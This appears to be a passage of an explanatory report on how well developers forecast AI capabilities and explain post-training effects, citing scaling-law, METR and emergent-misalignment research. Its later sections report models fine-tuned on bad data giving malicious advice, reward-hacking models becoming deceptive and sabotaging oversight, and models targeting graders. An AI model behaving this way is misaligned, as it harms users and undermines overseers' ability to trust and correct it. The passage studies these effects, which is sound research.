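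A forecast also depends on keeping the training recipe the same. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that a change in the data or the optimiser can alter the curve itself, so a developer who changes either may need a new set of small runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce, but reports that careful tuning gives usable laws even for models with a few million parameters.

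### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

For reinforcement learning, developers usually forecast the model's success rate rather than its loss. A success rate cannot follow a simple power law for long because it cannot rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

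R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is now the ceiling that the model approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 61% and B is 1, it will reach 43% at C_mid, 49% with twice that computation and 54% with four times.

The researchers, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. In their longest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extend a run that is already under way by a factor of two or three. That is a much shorter reach than in pretraining, where OpenAI and Marin used small models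 to predict the results of a separate large one.

The ceiling also depends on details that a developer might not expect to matter. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer with greater numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs turned out worse in long ones. The group wrote that reinforcement learning "remains more art than science", and proposed using its curves to identify early which methods were worth continuing.

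*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both fitted the training results almost perfectly. Extrapolations up to twice the computation were very reliable for mathematics, but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier. The straight line cannot hold indefinitely, because it would eventually pass 100%. According to the paper, the levelling-off usually appears too late for most research groups to see it.

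Even an accurate forecast of this kind predicts only the score. In most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the score was the share of correct answers to held-out problems from the same mathematics collection used in training. The score would also rise if the model had found a way to cheat the checker.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

These curves have some theory behind them. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the shape of their formula by comparing three predictors: an ideal one, the best possible transformer with N parameters, and the transformer a developer actually gets from one pass through D tokens. The ideal predictor's loss is E. The best transformer's loss is somewhat higher because its size is limited, and the trained transformer's loss is higher still because it has seen limited data. If the size penalty depends only on N and the data penalty only on D, the formula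 follows.

The theory is less helpful for predicting the exponents. Results for much simpler, two-layer networks suggest an exponent of 0.5 for the size penalty, and 0.5 is the highest exponent the theory allows for the data penalty. The measured exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, or 0.35 and 0.37 after the correction. Developers therefore have to measure the exponents, and do so again when they change the recipe.

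Other theories try to explain why loss follows a power law. Eric Michaud and colleagues propose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, a few needed constantly and most needed rarely. A model learns the most useful pieces first. If the frequencies at which the pieces are needed follow a power law, so does the loss from those the model hasn't yet learned. The total loss can then fall smoothly even if the model learns each piece suddenly. A smooth loss curve is weak evidence for this theory, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on experience of training models, says that people often understand these things "at a practitioner's level but not super well theoretically".

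### What an average cannot explain

Scaling laws are evidence that developers partly understand their models. Developers can often predict how a familiar kind of training will change the loss, and they can use that knowledge to train better models. But they can do this without knowing why a model gives a particular answer, just as a life insurer can forecast how many of its customers will die next year without knowing what any one of them will die of.

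The loss is an average over a great many tokens, so a large change on a few of them barely affects it. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns the safe dose of some drug, and a new model's probability for the correct token there falls from 90% to 1%. The average loss rises by only 0.000045. A forecast that is off by 0.2% on a loss of 2.0 has an error of 0.004, almost ninety times as large, so it could count as a success even though the model had become dangerous on that subject.

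The same problem arises with whole groups of texts. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and tracked the gaps in performance between different kinds of test material. They warn that the clean trends in overall scores hide differences between the groups being averaged. Similarly, OpenAI noted that a larger model may do worse on an individual HumanEval problem even though the average improves.

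People who build the models have also said that the loss explains little. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, quotes a speaker who called the loss predictable but said that lowering it brings "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

A scaling law could have predicted Llama's average loss before training, but it contains no information about the dates and Bible verses behind the model's mistake about 9.11 and 9.9.

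## Checking forecasts of what a model will be able to do

Accurate forecasts of loss have not given developers equally accurate forecasts of what their models will be able to do. One reason is that models with almost the same pretraining loss can have very different abilities. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared the two for several models. (He was also the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws.) oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

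| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The ability index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

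Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that taught o1 and o3 to reason at length. A developer can forecast the results of reinforcement learning separately, with the S-shaped curves described earlier, but each curve covers only the kind of task used to fit it.

### How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

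A model's abilities are hard to forecast even when it has only been through pretraining, partly because of how people score them. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps correct | Tasks completed |
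|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 81.7% |

When accuracy on each step rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of completed tasks rises by 11 percentage points. A smaller improvement, from 0.8 to 0.98, adds another 71 points. Someone who saw only the share of completed tasks might conclude that the model had suddenly gained a new ability.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to sudden jumps in ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. Wei and colleagues already suspected that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual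 progress, but they doubted that it explained everything, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sudden jumps in models' abilities came from how they were scored. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice questions. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

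This explains many of the jumps but is less helpful for predicting them. A customer who needs all ten steps done correctly cares about the last column of the table, where a small error in the forecast for each step becomes a large one. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.95 on each step, give or take 0.03, has to allow for anything between 43% and 82% of tasks being completed.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined across five model families and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 3%, so it gets the question wrong. A larger model gives the correct option 4%. It gets the question right if the wrong option stays at 3%,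 but not if that option rises to 5%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so forecasting the score also requires predicting the probabilities of particular wrong options.

Some sudden jumps in ability can be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models directly on a task and found that the jump then appeared at a smaller model size. By measuring how far extra training examples shifted that size, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. This warning is useful, but it covers a shorter range than forecasts of loss, and the method works only for tasks that someone has thought to test.

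### How often scores follow the loss

Developers often forecast benchmark scores in two steps. They predict the model's loss, then use a second curve to convert it into a score. Meta reported success with this method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It predicted how much probability its largest model would give to the correct answers on a science exam, then converted that into an accuracy forecast that was only slightly too low. OpenAI had similar success forecasting GPT-4's coding scores.

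Developers choose which forecasts to publish, so these successes don't show how often the method works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that scores improved predictably as the loss fell on only 39% of the tasks. On the others, the scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the pattern completely.

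The 39% figure comes from models that were small by frontier standards. Small models score near chance on many tasks, which makes any trend hard to see. The figure might be higher for large models, but developers have to make their forecasts from small ones, so real forecasts face the same difficulty.

### Extending trends over time

Outsiders rarely know a frontier model's loss, so they usually plot ability against release date instead. The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

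"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" tested 13 models on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, took eight hours. The researchers recorded more than 800 human attempts and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate as the tasks got longer. A model's horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

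In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the trend in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months.

A 50% success rate is too low for most work. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for an 80% success rate were about five times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives about eight minutes, but the exact figure is unreliable because it is so far from the measurements.

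The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks.

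The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. Its highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, five points above the record that GPT-6 Astra had set after its release in September. At the old rate, the highest score would have risen by only about two points in those two months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new score about a week later, which makes a fluke in the testing of one model less likely. Two models are still too few to establish that the trend has become steeper.

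It's also unclear how much better a model is if it scores five points higher. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units like degrees Celsius, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, the dispute over emergence applies to these trends too, because changing the scale could turn a steady trend into an accelerating one or the reverse. A forecast of the index can still be right or wrong, but people need to translate the score into particular tasks to know what a model can do.

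The translation is difficult because the gains are uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 improved greatly over Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others. Opus 5.5 remained ahead on two tests in which a judge assesses finished work.

### How outsiders' forecasts turned out

Around the start of 2025, 421 people entered a forecasting survey run by the AI Digest. Most of them were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

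| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts missed by ten percentage points on average. A forecast of no progress would have missed by 40 points, or by 30 if it used the scores of OpenAI's o3, which became known at about the same time. The group also predicted a score of 1.1 on a set of open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is human expert level, and the actual score was 1.13.

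The same people did worse when asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. They gave it a 30% chance, and it happened. One such event does not prove that 30% was wrong. In explaining their forecasts, many correctly said that models would struggle to invent new threats. But they did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, and such help was enough for the higher rating.

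Forecasts over longer periods have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he estimated that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the forecasts he compared it with. Models passed 32% within months and reached 94% by September 2026. A better forecast already existed when Todd made his, from the AI Digest group, which had expected 40% by the end of 2025.

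Todd identified two mistakes. He had expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again, and he had thought about percentages wrongly. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can rise much faster than they seem likely to.

He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. The researchers surveyed had published at leading conferences, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain the gap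 between their forecast and these reported results.

Some forecasts have been too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, when he was writing. Progress was not that fast, although the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days the year before.

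In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though it was measured on a different set of tasks. The early result was a weaker reason to abandon the forecast than it had seemed.

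The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions about AI in general, has a longer record. It made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were, but few other forecasters publish their failures.

### What insiders know

Todd found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

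Leaders of AI companies have seen models that the public hasn't, so their six-month forecasts may partly describe something that already exists. They also have a commercial reason to be optimistic. A forecast is not very precise if the event can arrive anywhere from on time to a year late. Their record is good evidence about the general pace of progress, but it doesn't show that they know which abilities the next model will have.

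METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's private data and interviewing its staff. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's ability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research might account for about 80% of it, but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and in informal polls some put AI's effect as high as 12-fold.

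People with full access to the records could therefore measure the acceleration but not determine its cause. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### What the trends were measuring

Kaplan's article also raises doubts about outsiders' explanations of the trends they have found. He wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high.

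Suppose a company doubles the computation for its next model and also finds methods that make each operation five times as useful. An outsider who wrongly guesses that the company used ten times the computation will find that the model's score fits the expected curve, so computation alone will seem to explain the improvement. If a chip shortage then kept the company from using more computation, the outsider would predict that progress would stop, but better methods might keep it going.

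Plotting METR's trend and Epoch's index against release dates avoids this weakness, because it doesn't require estimating computation. But release dates don't cause the trend, which reflects the combined effect of computation, algorithms, data, reinforcement learning and the software around the model, and will continue only while that combined effect does. These causes may also be hard to separate in practice, because researchers need computation to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

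The trends may mainly reflect ability at tasks that a computer can check, rather than ability in general. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and both are convenient for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

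Tests on real work show a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he calculated, time horizons extrapolated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

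The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. It compares real work with an extrapolation from Epoch's index rather than with METR's own measurements. Some real requests are also impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests are like that, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a company deciding which jobs to give a model.

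### Abilities found after release

All these forecasts are for a model used in a particular way, and people keep finding better ways to use existing models. The classic example is *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which tested a GPT-3 model that OpenAI already offered to customers. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems raised the model's accuracy on one set of problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Its parameters had not changed, so anyone who had measured its ability with plain questions had badly underestimated it.

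Tools have similar effects. When a model can run code, read the error message and try again, a single mistake no longer ruins the task, as it did in the ten-step example. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. By early 2026, agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser. These projects were far longer than the agents' measured horizons suggested they could complete.

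In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways to improve an existing model, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. They estimated that most of these methods improved results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. A developer that expects a dangerous ability to appear in its next, larger model may therefore find that someone can already get it from the current one with these methods.

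Developers can reduce this risk by testing a model with the best prompts and tools they have, and by leaving a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet. They also find abilities that they did not specifically train. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 was much better than earlier models at controlling robots, even on tasks for which it had never been explicitly trained. A successful test proves that the model has an ability, but a failed one shows only that the testers could not get the model to use it. (The incidents in which such abilities surprised developers come later.)

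### Which forecasts to trust, and for how long

Forecasts of broad averages are the most reliable, especially for tasks that a computer can check. Over about a year, informed outsiders have predicted benchmark scores with an average error of no more than 10 points, though they have occasionally missed by 20. That is far better than assuming no change, and good enough for planning. A developer can predict a single benchmark more accurately if its small models already succeed at least sometimes and it keeps its training recipe the same. However, Lourie and colleagues' results are a reason to ask how many other benchmarks the developer tried.

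Trust should fall quickly as the forecast period gets longer, because small disagreements about the pace compound. Two forecasts that start from the same time horizon, one with it doubling every seven months and the other every 3.6, will differ by a factor of 1.8 after six months, 3 after a year and 9 after two years. Both rates come from METR's data for different periods. Kwa and colleagues' original trend implied that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that length around September 2027 at the faster rate, and by the middle of 2028 even at the slower one.

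Nobody has shown that they can reliably forecast a particular new ability, such as whether the next model will find a certain kind of security flaw or help an amateur with a dangerous experiment. A developer can give a range of dates for such an ability and test for it often. But it has little basis for promising that a model will lack the ability, since the least accurate forecasts of 2025 were about things that many people thought AI could not yet do.

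## Checking explanations of what training did to behaviour

Post-training often changes a model's behaviour more than developers intend. If developers fully understood post-training, they could predict the unintended effects of a new set of examples or a new reward, and afterwards identify what caused them. Researchers test this understanding with controlled experiments, training copies of a model with one difference in the training and comparing the results.

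### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Here "emergent" describes behaviour that appears outside the area of training, rather than an ability that appears suddenly as models grow.

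Even researchers at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, called the result surprising in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). People would describe the training as "producing insecure code" and its effect as "being generally evil", and nothing in the first description suggests the second.

To test how general the effect was, Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For every question they generated a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave every copy the same 44 test prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something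 illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, counterfeiting and starting a Ponzi scheme.

The copies trained on correct answers served as controls. They did not become misaligned, so the cause had to be the wrong answers rather than fine-tuning as such. The team also varied the model and the method of training:

| Training | Result |
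|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers in one subject | Broad misalignment |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same subject | No misalignment |
| Fine-tuning a model without safety training on wrong answers | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment in many subjects |
| Reinforcement learning that leads to cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

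The reinforcement learning experiments used o3-mini, a reasoning model. They are informative because a reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer. The model had no example answers from which to copy a malicious style. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it in some form.

Other results would have been hard to guess. Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones, partly because models trained on the obvious kind gave more absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent. Safety training made little difference to the effect of fine-tuning but weakened the effect of reinforcement learning, and the team had only a hypothesis about why. It also found that an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training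 sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Fine-tuning that version on harmless human-written text made the problem worse.

### An explanation in terms of characters

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas, the characters a model can write as. During pretraining, GPT-4o learns to continue text by and about many kinds of people, including villains, in character. Training on bad advice then makes it more likely to write as the characters who would give that advice. Because those characters also say other harmful things, the model's answers become worse on every subject.

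A made-up example shows how writing as a villain more often could reduce the loss on bad advice. Suppose the model gives a certain piece of bad advice 1% of the time when it writes as a careful assistant and 50% of the time when it writes as a villain, and it writes as a villain 1% of the time. The overall probability of the bad advice is about 1.5%, which gives a loss of 4.2. If training makes the model write as a villain 50% of the time, the probability rises to 25.5% and the loss falls to 1.4.

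Training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to give bad advice only about cars. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer one narrow fine-tuning run towards such a solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned in general. A narrow solution may still exist, but ordinary training does not seem to reach it easily.

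To test the persona explanation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o and measured how misaligned its answers became. Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most powerful was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others were related to sarcasm.

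Adding the toxic persona feature to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The team limited the strength of each intervention so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona in their chains of thought, which fits the explanation but is weaker evidence than the interventions.

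The toxic persona feature was also useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong health advice, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the data was wrong; for insecure code, the figure was 75%. But the feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. These percentages are not safe limits, since other researchers have altered models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

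Only 35 steps of training on secure code reduced the model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully undoing the effect of the original training on insecure code.

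The explanation is incomplete, because adding the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mixture of faults in any of the fine-tuned models. The case was also an easy one, because the team already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When the researchers ranked features without using those questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features still ranked in the top 100. They did not know how well they could use such a ranking to identify which features caused a fault that nobody had yet seen.

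Features identified after fine-tuning might also describe the change in behaviour rather than cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. It compares interventions on these directions with interventions on random sets of the same size, because altering enough directions of any kind might disrupt a model's behaviour. The later misalignment drew on the persona directions, which is good evidence that they existed before the harmful fine-tuning.

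Zhang and colleagues came closer to forecasting emergent misalignment, which affects answers to some questions much more than others. They found that a model's activations on the questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This helps a developer who already suspects that a dataset is harmful to work out where the harm will appear, but it would not have helped anyone in 2024 foresee that insecure code could cause emergent misalignment.

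### Tracing behaviour to training data

If personas come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the text that produced them. Data attribution is the search for the training examples behind a behaviour. The most reliable method is to train the model again without the suspected examples and see whether the behaviour disappears. Comparisons between copies trained on right and wrong answers work this way. This is practical with 6,000 examples, but no developer can repeat pretraining on trillions of tokens for each document it suspects.

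Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a method that takes less compute on four open models. They compared each model before and after harmful fine-tuning and found stronger features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters, and weaker features connected with safety and the assistant's identity. Adding single features to a well-behaved model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

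These documents are roughly what the persona explanation predicts, so they support it. But a document can activate a feature without having taught it to the model. A villain story written after the model was trained would probably activate the same features. To show that the stories were the cause, researchers would have to train a new model without them and check whether insecure code still made it misaligned.

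The number of documents is another limit. If the million documents that Vetter and colleagues searched averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain a billion tokens, about one fifteen-thousandth of the amount used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. A behaviour may also depend on thousands of documents that each contribute so little that removing any one would make no measurable difference, in which case no short list of examples could account for it.

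Attribution can also work from the model back to the data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning biases a model's activations so strongly that researchers can identify the subject of the training with simple tools. This could help an auditor who has the original and fine-tuned models but not the data. A commercial model's post-training covers many subjects, so its traces are probably harder to separate.

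### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of this assumes that a person who found the responsible data would recognise it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then have it do something unrelated, such as continue the sequence 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the resulting numbers, which contain no mention of cats. The student still sometimes becomes obsessed with cats, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

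A developer who searched this data for references to animals would find none and might conclude that it was harmless. Methods that look for documents about a subject would have the same problem, since the numbers aren't about anything. The developer could find the difference by training a second student on numbers from an ordinary teacher and comparing the two, but only if they thought to ask about cats.

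Researchers still dispute the cause. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers later reported it in Google's Gemma 3. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a developer might avoid the problem by training all the weights.

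That paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the same explanation applies to the GPT models, where the effect was most reliable. OpenAI could check, since it knows how the service works.

### When cheating on tasks spreads

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of the same problem than artificial training data such as insecure code or invented bad advice, because it arises during ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The usual misalignment test found 0% misalignment in these models, but other tests showed that they had become more deceptive, more prone to making things up and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active.

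Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also studied how reward hacking spreads. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the study as evidence that training on open cheating makes models misbehave in unrelated situations. A possible reason is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task properly. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

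One remedy, inoculation prompting, follows from this idea. The developer changes the training prompt to permit or request the cheating. The model still cheats, but the prompt now allows it, so the reward no longer trains the model to act against its instructions. If the remedy works, a model can learn different things from the same behaviour depending on the instructions that accompany it. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial solution that can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. It passes a test of changing behaviour on purpose, but a developer would still have to measure how much of the problem remained.

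### Pleasing the grader or doing the task

A model whose goal is to do what its developer intended and a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second kind a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker may become unreliable when it isn't being graded or when the grader makes mistakes.

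Developers cannot be sure which kind of model they have from reading its chain of thought. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. OpenAI has also reported that, late in a training run focused on abilities, some of the reasoning became so elaborate that staff struggled to answer simple questions such as "does the model think it is in training?"

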